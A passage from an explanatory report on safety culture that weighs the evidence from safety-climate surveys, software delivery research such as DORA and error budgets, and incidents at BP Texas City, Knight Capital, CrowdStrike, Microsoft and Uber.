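*Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* (Khoshakhlagh, Al Sulaie and colleagues, 2023) found a similar overlap with stress in a survey of 1,530 men at an Iranian petrochemical company. Safety climate had a correlation of −0.52 with a score that combined the number and severity of each man's accidents. When the researchers added job stress to their model, climate had no clear direct effect on the score, only an indirect one through stress. They concluded that managing stress could reduce accidents. But the men filled in the questionnaires after the accidents had happened, so the accidents could have caused some of the stress.

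Studies of US fire departments have the same weakness. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed firefighters and medical staff about their departments and about injuries in the previous 12 months. In the first round, with 22,719 people in 275 departments, each extra point out of 100 for supervisors' support was associated with about 5 per cent lower odds of injury, and each extra point for management commitment with about 2 per cent lower odds. For the second round, the paper highlights lower odds only in volunteer departments, where just 34 people reported an injury.

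### Past injuries also change the answers

Employees who have just seen a colleague injured are likely to think less of the company's safety procedures. Beus and colleagues argued that studies comparing a survey with earlier injuries therefore test whether injuries affect safety climate, although most were meant to test whether climate affects injuries.

When Beus and colleagues separated the two kinds of study, earlier injuries predicted a group's climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.24. The difference is very small, the sets of studies are also small (251 groups in one and 448 in the other), and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Clarke had found the opposite order. Employees' belief that managers are committed to safety, which is one part of climate, also predicted later injuries better than earlier injuries predicted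 that belief, at −0.30 compared with −0.22.

Differences between the questionnaires may also explain part of the gap. Many include questions about how dangerous the job is, which Beus and colleagues did not count as climate, since firefighting is dangerous even in an excellent department. In the backward-looking studies of groups, an average of 28 per cent of the questions were about something other than climate, compared with 4 per cent in the forward-looking studies. Among those backward-looking studies, the ones with more such questions found stronger relationships. The gap might therefore shrink or disappear if every study used the same questionnaire.

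Both relationships exist and are of similar size. This makes it hard to treat a correlation as evidence that climate prevents injuries, even if the survey came first. Suppose a builder has one crew working on roofs and another fitting kitchens. The roofers have more accidents, so they rate the company's safety lower. The next year they have more accidents again because they still work on roofs. Their survey answers predicted those injuries, but higher ratings would not have prevented them.

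Researchers need to measure injuries, then climate, then injuries again, to see whether climate improves on predictions from past injuries alone. Few have followed workers for that long. Neal and Griffin followed workers for five years, according to Morrow and colleagues. They found that a better group climate led to more motivation, which led to safer behaviour. Safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year, but climate itself did not. An effect that passes through several steps may be real but too weak to detect.

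Scores also become less predictive with time. Among the 11 forward-looking samples, the relationship between scores and injuries was weaker in those that counted injuries over a longer period. A new manager, a merger or a different machine can change a workplace within months, so last year's score may no longer describe it.

### Injuries that nobody reports

All these studies depend on accurate injury counts, which many workplaces do not have. Beus and colleagues cited a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office suggesting that employees may leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported. Their reasons include fear of being disciplined or of losing rewards for a clean record.

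Under-reporting makes injury totals too low, and it probably also makes comparisons between sites unfair, because some sites under-report more than others. Khoshakhlagh and colleagues cited research by Probst and others in which organisations with a poorer safety climate had more under-reporting. Suppose one site has 40 injuries a year and employees report 80 per cent of them, while a site with a poorer safety climate has 80 injuries and employees report 40 per cent. Both sites record 32 injuries, so a researcher would find no relationship between climate and injuries, although the second site had twice as many.

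This kind of under-reporting makes surveys look less useful than they are. The opposite bias occurs when the same people rate the climate and report their own injuries, because an unhappy employee may remember more injuries and also rate the climate lower. Christian and colleagues could roughly check for this bias by comparing sources of injury data. For groups, the correlation between climate and injuries was −0.42 when the injuries came from medical or official records and −0.21 when employees reported them. This bias therefore does not seem to have produced the result, although only two group samples used employees' own reports.

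When a company tries to improve its safety culture, recorded injuries, like near-miss reports, may rise because employees who used to under-report them no longer fear punishment. A board that expects the injury rate to fall within a year may then cancel a programme that is working.

### Trials that tried to change the climate

Researchers can learn more about causes by changing the climate in some groups and leaving others alone. Dov Zohar, whose surveys of Israeli factories began this field, published such a trial with supervisors in 2002. Researchers regularly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisor, then told each supervisor how often safety had come up. The supervisors began discussing safety more often. Minor injuries fell and climate scores rose in their groups, while the comparison groups changed little.

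This trial is better evidence of cause than any of the correlations, because the comparison groups show what would probably have happened without the intervention. It also suggests a cheap method, since supervisors already talk to their workers. But the trial concerned minor injuries in one organisation. It also changed both what supervisors did and how workers saw them, so injuries may have fallen because supervisors corrected dangerous habits on the spot, regardless of what workers thought of the safety climate.

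Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, surveyed employees at another factory at the start of a programme to encourage safe behaviour and again a year later. Employees' views on the importance of safety training predicted how safely they worked. The correlation between the change in climate scores and the change in behaviour was high, at 0.56, but not statistically significant. A correlation that high can be non-significant only with about a dozen groups or fewer, so the study was too small to settle whether climate and behaviour change together. Given this result, a manager should not take a better survey score as proof that people are working more safely.

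Hospitals have run much larger programmes. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues worked with more than 100 intensive-care units to prevent infections from the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Doctors followed a short checklist, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, just as a sailor can halt work on a carrier's flight deck. The units also ran a programme to improve their safety culture. The researchers reported in 2006 that infections had fallen sharply, and many people took this as proof that changing a culture could prevent infections.

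But the Michigan programme had no comparison group. England later introduced a similar programme, called Matching Michigan, in stages, so researchers could compare units already in the programme with units still waiting to join. Infections fell greatly in both groups. In 2013 Julian Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections, which English hospitals were already working to reduce.

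The English result means that nobody can credit the whole fall in Michigan to the programme. The programme may still have worked, because English hospitals had already adopted many of the same practices and the waiting units knew what was coming. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the new culture from that of the checklist, since cleaning a patient's skin with the right antiseptic prevents infections even where everyone is afraid of the senior doctor.

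### Texas City and the wrong kind of safety record

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded and killed 15 people. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its American refineries.

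The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had relied on its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were under control. That rate is a poor measure of process safety, the prevention of rare large accidents such as explosions. Most recorded injuries are slips, strains and cuts. A company can prevent many of them with better boots and handrails without making a tower any less likely to overflow.

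Suppose a refinery has 20 recorded injuries a year, and a campaign about handrails cuts them to 10. In the same year, managers postpone repairs to the refinery's alarms, which raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The refinery's injury record has improved, even though an explosion is now ten times as likely.

Consultants surveyed and interviewed employees at Texas City shortly before the explosion, and many said they feared a catastrophe, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's later investigation. Anyone deciding where to send inspectors in early 2005 would have learned more from these answers than from the injury rate. But this one case does not prove that surveys predict explosions, since workers elsewhere may have had similar fears that never came true.

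The nuclear study also suggests that personal injuries and process safety are different problems. In 2010, the survey score correlated clearly with reactor shutdowns but hardly at all with worker injuries. The difference was smaller in 2011, when the correlation with injuries was −0.25, just short of statistical significance.

In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) tested process safety more directly. They surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a large manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals, using 12 statements, some of them taken from the Baker panel's survey. They compared the answers with each site's fires, releases and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after.

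The statement most closely related to accidents was "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site". Sites that scored higher on it had fewer minor fires and explosions, with correlations of −0.40 for the year before and −0.44 for the year after. Ratings of how promptly safety problems were corrected had a similar relationship with minor fires. Employees can see whether a leak has been cleaned up, even though they may be poor judges of equipment such as a relief valve.

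These results look weaker given the number of tests. The researchers calculated 288 correlations and found 15 that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 14. All 15 were in the expected direction and all but one concerned housekeeping or prompt correction, a pattern that chance is less likely to produce. But fires and releases often occur at the same sites, so one coincidence could show up in several correlations. Large, old sites may also be both untidier and more prone to fires.

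The survey statement that operators could shut down equipment when a safety device failed had no clear relationship with incidents of any kind. Payne and colleagues suggested that some statements failed to predict incidents because nearly all the company's sites did well on them. This is a poor explanation for the shutdown statement, because sites differed on it as much as on any other in the survey. Perhaps operators answered according to the official policy, since few of them would have had to test it. The power to stop work is central to most accounts of safety culture, so the result suggests that a survey question may not predict incidents even if the idea behind it is sound.

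The company also had a category for the most serious incidents, including those with more than $150,000 of damage, but there were too few to analyse.

### Why disasters are too rare to count

More data from the same company would probably not have solved this problem. Suppose an ordinary site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, and a good safety culture halves it to 1 in 2,000. A researcher wants to compare a group of sites with a good culture and a group without one. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, called 80 per cent power, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it does not. The number of site-years needed in each group is roughly

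n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly accident rates, 0.001 and 0.0005. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The result is 7.84 × 0.00149875 ÷ 0.00000025, or about 47,000 site-years in each group.

If the researcher divided the 63 sites in the nuclear study equally between the groups, the comparison would take about 1,500 years and require about 70 major accidents. Even if a good culture cut the accident rate by 90%, the researcher would need roughly 11,000 site-years in each group.

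A study that finds no effect on disasters is therefore weak evidence that culture has none, because it would probably have found no effect even if culture halved the risk.

Common events are far easier to study. If sites average one unplanned shutdown a year and a good culture halves that, about 47 site-years in each group are enough to detect the difference. The nuclear plants averaged about one shutdown each in 2010, so Morrow and colleagues could find a relationship with only 63 sites. Other researchers study small fires and minor injuries for the same reason.

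They then have to assume that whatever reduces the small events also reduces the large ones. Texas City shows that this assumption can be badly wrong for slips and falls. It is more plausible for small fires or failed alarms, which can be early steps towards an explosion, but the correlations cannot establish it. If survey scores correlate at −0.3 with small fires, and small fires correlate at 0.3 with explosions, the scores could still be uncorrelated with explosions. To test the assumption, engineers have to work out how a particular small failure could grow into a large one.

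Accident investigators can trace the steps from a neglected repair or an ignored warning to an explosion. They have named safety culture as a contributing cause of the Texas City refinery explosion, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, among others. They cannot estimate from these cases how much a poor culture raises the risk, because they rarely examine refineries and reactors that had the same faults but no accident.

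## Can software teams be both fast and reliable?

Many software teams release changes every day and have few serious failures. They break things fairly often, but most of the failures are small, show up within minutes and end when an engineer restores the previous version. Small failures are also common enough for teams to count them and see whether a new practice helps, whereas refinery explosions are too rare for this. The same practices work less well when a single failure does great harm before anyone can stop it.

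### Small changes that are easy to reverse

In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim, who helped start the best-known surveys of software delivery, recalls that many companies considered software releases dangerous not much more than a decade ago. Releases often involved hundreds of manual steps and caused so much chaos that companies made them only once a year. If a release has 200 steps and people get each one right 99 per cent of the time, they will get them all right only about 13 per cent of the time.

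Releasing rarely also made each release larger. If the service fails after 100 changes go out together, the cause could be any one of them, or a clash between any of 4,950 pairs. When a change goes out alone, engineers know where to look first. Many teams therefore began to release small changes often, and automated the steps that people used to do by hand. According to Kim, Amazon was making 136,000 releases a day in 2015.

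Before a change goes out, automated tests check whether it breaks anything that worked before. These tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so teams use staged release to limit the damage from the others. A team first gives the new version to a few users or computers, known as canaries. It extends the release to larger groups if nothing goes wrong for a set time, and restores the old version if something does.

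Some companies also cause failures on purpose. Engineers at Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly switches off the company's servers during working hours, when people are there to respond. The intern who took Facebook down for 30 minutes was running a cruder test of the same kind. Running such tests regularly shows a team whether its backups work before it needs them.

After a real failure, many teams hold a blameless review, which adapts aviation's "just culture" to software. If an engineer deletes a customer database with one mistyped command, colleagues ask why a single command could do that and why the latest backup was a week old, rather than looking for someone to punish. The company can still discipline reckless acts separately.

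Tests and small changes make failures rarer, and staged release and quick reversal limit the harm each failure does. A team that does all of this can release often without too much risk, which is roughly what Facebook was aiming for when it changed its motto to "move fast with stable infra".

### Google's error budget

Developers want to launch new features, but launches cause many of a service's failures. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, settle the resulting argument with a number. The company first chooses an availability target, the share of time that a service should work. As O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains, the rest is the service's error budget:

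error budget = 1 − availability target.

A target of 99.9 per cent leaves a budget of 0.1 per cent, so the service may fail for 43.2 minutes in thirty days. With a target of 99.99 per cent, it may fail for only 4.3 minutes.

Ideally, developers use all of a service's error budget, the amount of unreliability it is allowed, on the risks of launching quickly. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google engineer calls 100 per cent reliability the wrong target for nearly everything, because each further gain costs much more than the last and benefits users less.

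Staged release reduces how much of the budget a bad change uses. If a bad change takes 30 minutes to notice and reverse and reaches everyone, it uses 30 of the month's 43.2 minutes. If it reaches only 1 per cent of users, and the team weights failures by the share of users affected, it uses 0.3 minutes. The team could make 144 such mistakes in a month before the budget ran out.

Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that overspends its error budget within a four-week window halts all changes except a few urgent kinds and works on reliability instead. The window moves forward each day. With a 30-day window and a budget of 43.2 minutes, a service that failed for 30 minutes on 1 June and 20 minutes on 11 June would have overspent by 6.8 minutes. Its team could resume releases on 1 July, when the first outage drops out of the count.

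An error budget is the kind of advance agreement that Kroll and colleagues recommended, but teams may not follow it strictly after the worst outages. Google Cloud (2018) acknowledged that a month without releases might not be acceptable in practice if one outage used up the whole month's budget, but recommended at least slowing releases drastically.

An error budget makes sense only if failures are mild enough to add together. A shop whose website is down for 43 minutes loses some sales. A car whose brakes failed once in every 1,000 uses would also meet a 99.9 per cent target, but a driver who braked 50 times a day would have a brake failure about once every 20 days. The budget also counts only past failures, so a team can have used none of it before its first disaster.

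### What the DORA surveys measure

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research group that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. Nearly 5,000 technology workers answered its survey in June and July 2025. DORA measures two aspects of software delivery: throughput, or how quickly changes reach users, and instability, or how often releases go wrong. The first three measures in the table cover throughput, and the last two cover instability.

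| Measure | Meaning | Answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from committing new code to running it for users | 24% said less than a day |
| Deployment frequency | How often new code goes out | 23% said at least once a day |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time needed to recover from a bad release | 57% said less than a day |
| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair | 38% said more than 16 per cent |
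| Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned repairs | 47% said more than 16 per cent |

DORA then sorted the respondents into seven groups by these and other measures, such as burnout. Two of the groups, together 40 per cent of respondents, did well on both speed and stability, and DORA concluded that the trade-off between the two is a myth. Slow teams were not necessarily struggling, as another 15 per cent of respondents worked slowly on stable systems and reported good products and little burnout.

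DORA has also used its surveys to study culture. It turned Westrum's generative type into statements, such as that nobody punishes people for bringing bad news and that failures lead to inquiry. Respondents rate how far they agree with each statement, and their average rating is the score. Teams with higher scores have tended to deliver software better. The score puts Westrum's three types on a single scale, which suits statistical analysis but treats a bureaucratic organisation as a half-generative one. The surveys also share a weakness with many safety climate studies, in that the same person rates both the culture and the results.

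### Is the trade-off a myth?

DORA's groups show that some teams are both faster and more stable than others, but not that any one team could speed up without breaking more. An experienced driver may be both faster and safer than a learner, but is still more likely to crash at 150 km/h than at 100.

If speed and stability were unrelated, about a quarter of teams would be above the midpoint on both. DORA's figure of 40 per cent is clearly higher, although its groups do not divide exactly at the midpoint. Speed and stability are probably related, but they may have a common cause. A company with money, good tools and a product made of separate parts can change one part quickly without disturbing the rest. A team with an old, tangled system would not become stable just by releasing more often.

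DORA is also inconsistent about one small group of teams, 7 per cent of respondents. It presents them as a warning about speed without stability, but elsewhere describes their throughput as low.

All these figures are people's own estimates. DORA intends its measures to describe a single application, but it asks respondents how often "your organization" releases code, so a person on a slow team at a fast company could report either the team's pace or the company's. People can also badly misjudge their own speed. DORA cites a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19 per cent while the developers believed they were 20 per cent more efficient.

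Some researchers have tried to collect the figures automatically from stored code, but this method has problems. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (2026) does not count a failed build as a failed change. A build can fail before any user sees the new code, so the number of failed builds is not a measure of failed changes.

DORA's measures also do not account for how much harm a failure does. A misplaced button and a lost database each count as one failed change if both need immediate repair. Only about 9 per cent of respondents reported a failure rate of 2 per cent or less, which puts their teams among the best in the survey, but a nuclear operator could not accept that rate for changes to its emergency cooling. The surveys are good evidence that frequent releases and ordinary reliability can coexist, mostly in services that can recover from a failure, but they provide almost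 no evidence about rare disasters.

### AI coding tools increase both speed and instability

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25 per cent increase in the use of AI was associated with 1.5 per cent lower throughput and 7.2 per cent higher instability. By 2025, when 90 per cent of respondents used AI at work, heavier use was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. These estimates compare people in otherwise similar circumstances who rely on AI to different degrees, so they do not prove that AI caused the differences.

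Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, wrote the chapter that calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. Harvey (2025) also wrote, in a summary of the year's research in *DORA 2025*, that AI improves throughput "but often at the cost of stability". Both statements can be true if avoiding the trade-off takes work. DORA attributes the loss of stability to teams adapting to produce code faster while their systems for testing and releasing it have not caught up. Harvey told TechTarget it was no surprise that speed came first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

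DORA tested whether teams can tolerate more failures if AI also helps them make repairs faster. It found no sign that AI use reduced the harm from instability, which was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

Records of developers' activity give a less favourable picture of speed. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers with AI assistants completed 21 per cent more tasks and merged 98 per cent more code changes, while their organisations' delivery figures stayed flat. The extra code may have been waiting for review. Faros AI has a commercial interest in such measurements, but its data do not depend on developers' impressions.

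DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) builds on existing research rather than reporting a new annual survey. It predicts that most organisations will have a temporary drop in productivity and a period of instability when they adopt AI. Part of the reason is what DORA calls the "verification tax", the time developers spend checking code they did not write.

The 2025 survey may already understate the problem. In it, 61 per cent of respondents said they never let AI work largely unsupervised. By 2026, DORA was describing an "agentic era" in which AI systems carry out whole sequences of tasks. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (October 2026) described how Spotify reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse releases after AI increased the number of changes. If a company doubles its changes and the same share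 fail, it has twice as many failures to deal with.

Some faults in AI-written code may not show up at first. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) argues that the rework rate, which DORA introduced in 2024, is the measure most likely to reveal them, because it counts later repairs as well as releases that fail immediately.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software release. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains how this happened.

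Knight's order-routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. In 2003 the company stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

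In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused its on-off switch. From 27 July, staff copied the new code to eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Knight staged the release, but this did not help, probably because no orders used the switch until the programme began on 1 August. From about 8 a.m. that day, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30.

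Seven servers then worked correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into millions, and Knight traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which reactivated Power Peg there too and made the losses worse.

Knight did not check that all eight servers had the same code, a simple step that the SEC thought could have averted the event. Knight also lacked an automatic stop. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could halt trading, and the unwanted positions grew to several billion dollars.

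Knight recovered from its one failed release in less than an hour, which would put it among the fastest 21 per cent of respondents on DORA's scale. That was still too slow, because the firm was losing about $10 million a minute. According to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor.

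Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The company fixed that system without considering whether others could also send mistaken orders. A blameless review would have the same weakness if it stopped at the immediate fault.

### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers a small file describing new signs of attack. About 8.5 million computers crashed, and many got stuck restarting and crashing, which disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's news report *CrowdStrike*.

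CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one part of the software expecting 21 inputs while another supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program had never needed to read it. The tests also accepted any value there, so they missed the fault. The new file required a particular value, which made the program try to read past the end of its list and crash the computer.

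Several safeguards could have prevented the crash, including a test that used a specific value for the 21st item and a check that the program was not reading past the end of the list. The crash spread so far because CrowdStrike did not release such files in stages. It treated them as configuration data, not code, whereas Google's example policy counts data changes as releases.

Security companies have a good reason to hurry, since every hour of delay may leave customers open to a new attack. But even a short trial would have revealed this fault, because it crashed computers almost at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a thousand of the computers that later crashed, about 8,500 would have failed. The company has since released such files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and has let customers choose when to receive them.

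CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did little for the computers that had already crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. About 99 per cent of the usual number of computers were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

### Which practices work when nobody can undo the failure

Reversing a release restores the software but doesn't undo the damage already done. Dangerous systems therefore need an automatic stop that acts before the harm becomes serious, and a safe state for the system to enter. A trading program can stop sending orders. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs backup controls that don't have the same fault as the main system. Knight's mistake with the seven servers is also a reason to rehearse a reversal before anyone needs it.

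Staged release carries over to other systems only if the first stage cannot do serious harm and lasts long enough for faults to appear. It would have suited CrowdStrike, but it suits braking software less well because a fault could injure people in the first 1,000 cars. A carmaker could begin by running the new software alongside the old, without letting it control the brakes, and comparing their decisions, much as the regulators of gene splicing insisted on containment first. This comparison still would not reveal a fault that takes five years to develop.

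Small changes and automated tests carry over more easily because they help engineers find faults before release, but small changes take more work in an industry where each one needs separate approval. Engineers can also inject faults on a test rig or in a simulator, for example by cutting off a sensor while the brakes are in use. CrowdStrike's tests would have been more useful if they had included the input that everyone assumed would never matter.

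Blameless reviews need little adaptation, because much of the idea came from aviation. But a team that cannot tolerate failures has to review near misses and ignored warnings instead, such as Knight's 97 e-mails.

An allowance for failures, such as Google's 43.2 minutes of downtime a month, makes no sense for explosions or brake failures. Teams can still agree in advance to halt releases when a warning sign appears, such as the carmaker's one late stop in 400 tests.

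## What happened when software companies had to adopt a safety culture?

Microsoft, Uber and Cruise each tried to change its culture under outside pressure after serious harm. Microsoft made Windows harder to attack after 2002, but in 2024 a US government board found its security culture inadequate. After one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, Uber created a safety department for its self-driving unit, and later sold the unit. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, lost much of its senior leadership after a crash in 2023, and its owner stopped funding the taxis a year later.

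### Microsoft stops work to fix security

Microsoft uses the term "security culture" because the main hazard in its products is an attacker who exploits a flaw. It faces the same conflict that INSAG described for nuclear plants, since programmers looking for flaws are not writing new features.

Before 2002, Microsoft was slow to give up convenience for security. The Register complained that the company needed years of public humiliation before it stopped Outlook, its e-mail program, from automatically launching harmful programs. According to Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, a series of attacks including "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda led Bill Gates, the company's chairman, to act.

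Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, also helped to persuade Gates. In December 2001 he spoke at a two-hour meeting with Gates about how security flaws arise, and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*. Gates had read it by the following Monday, Howard recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). On 15 January 2002 Gates told all employees in a memo that security now took precedence over features. The analyst Michael Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance than the others because it came from the top.

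Microsoft then set aside development time for security training to show that it meant this. The USENIX conference slide *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* records the plan for 7,000 programmers to stop development in February for the training. The company later created the Security Development Lifecycle, which builds security checks into each stage of making a product. For example, designers ask how an attacker might misuse a feature before anyone writes its code. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* explains that the purpose was to catch problems early that people might previously have patched at the end.

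The results were hard to measure, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had predicted in *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) within days of the memo. One obvious measure, the number of vulnerabilities (exploitable flaws) that people find in a product after its release, depends on how hard they look. If a new version of Windows has half as many flaws and researchers search it twice as thoroughly, they may find as many as before. Like DORA's change fail rate, a simple count also ignores how much harm each flaw could do. A falling count would be encouraging, but it could not show how much of the improvement came from the new method.

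Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reported after ten years that specialists inside and outside the company thought the initiative had made Windows significantly harder to compromise. This is only their judgement, but some of them had no stake in Microsoft's success.

### Microsoft has to do it again

In the summer of 2023, hackers working for the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to enter mailboxes on Exchange Online, the company's e-mail service. They breached 22 organisations and targeted hundreds of people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Claims Journal (2024). They took about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone, Urgent Communications reported in *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

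The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that examined major cyberattacks for the US government, published its findings on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack in April 2024. The Board said the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", according to the summary reproduced in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024). It blamed a series of avoidable errors, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and said the company had given too little priority to security spending and managing risk.

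A change in Microsoft's business may be part of the explanation. The reforms of 2002 dealt mainly with flaws in programs that customers ran on their own computers. By 2023 Microsoft also stored its customers' e-mail and held the keys to it, and careful programming could not protect those keys if they were badly guarded. The IAEA had warned that a strong culture can become unsuitable when conditions change. But the Board's complaint about priorities suggests that Microsoft had also stopped following Gates's rule, which would have applied equally to an online service.

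Microsoft had begun its second reform, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board reported. Its slogan, "Security above all else", restates the rule. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. This is more than 50 times the work 7,000 programmers could do in a month.

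Paul Thurrott, a journalist who covers Microsoft, was unimpressed by the company's claim that this was the largest such effort in history. He pointed out in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* that Microsoft had not halted development of its main products this time, although he thought it seemed sincere. His objection matters because a halt forces a company to choose between security and features in full view of its staff. A large company can spend heavily on security without making that choice.

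Microsoft also changed what it expects of individuals. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* reported that every employee's performance review now covers security and that 99 per cent had completed compulsory training. Neither fact is strong evidence of employees' assumptions, because someone can finish a course and still believe that a manager will care more about the launch date.

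Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) announced that three of the initiative's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft set these objectives and judged its own progress towards them, though its previous report, the *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025), related the work to a recognised cybersecurity framework, so customers could compare it with an outside standard. Microsoft could improve its security and still suffer more breaches, because attackers now use AI to find flaws faster, so the number of successful attacks will not be a simple test of its progress either.

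### One person watching Uber's car

Uber, the ride-hailing company, set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. By March 2018 the group had more than 1,000 staff. In Tempe, Arizona, it employed 254 operators, who sat in its 40 test cars and took over when the software made a mistake. The group had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. These details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

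Uber's software could recognise pedestrians, but it did not account for them crossing a road away from a crossing. Managers knew that people did this, because operators often encountered it and practised for it with motorised dummies. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the cars, to avoid possible interference between the two companies' radars. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, were using two, according to Fortune (2019).

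Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left one person to catch whatever the software missed. People get worse at monitoring a machine as it becomes more reliable, and they are very bad at it when the machine nearly always works. Uber had cameras filming its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so they probably missed many other violations.

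On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when Elaine Herzberg began to push her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it changed the classification, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path.

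The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because many such alarms were false and the operator was supposed to take over. In that second, a car travelling at 45 mph covers 20 metres. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit and killed Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

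Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. That repetition may have made the arrangement seem safe, as 1,500 cuts had for Hollnagel's saw operator.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their inattention, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg had taken drugs that may have impaired her judgement, and Arizona barely supervised the testing. Federal rules did not require the Volvo braking system, so Uber broke no safety standard by switching it off.

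### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. After internal and external reviews, Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

Uber put two operators in each car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer waited before braking. Uber also created a safety department independent of the engineers developing the car, and let any employee ask to halt testing.

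Uber's new head of operational safety, who had long experience in aviation, began to set up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. The company expected the work to take until 2024.

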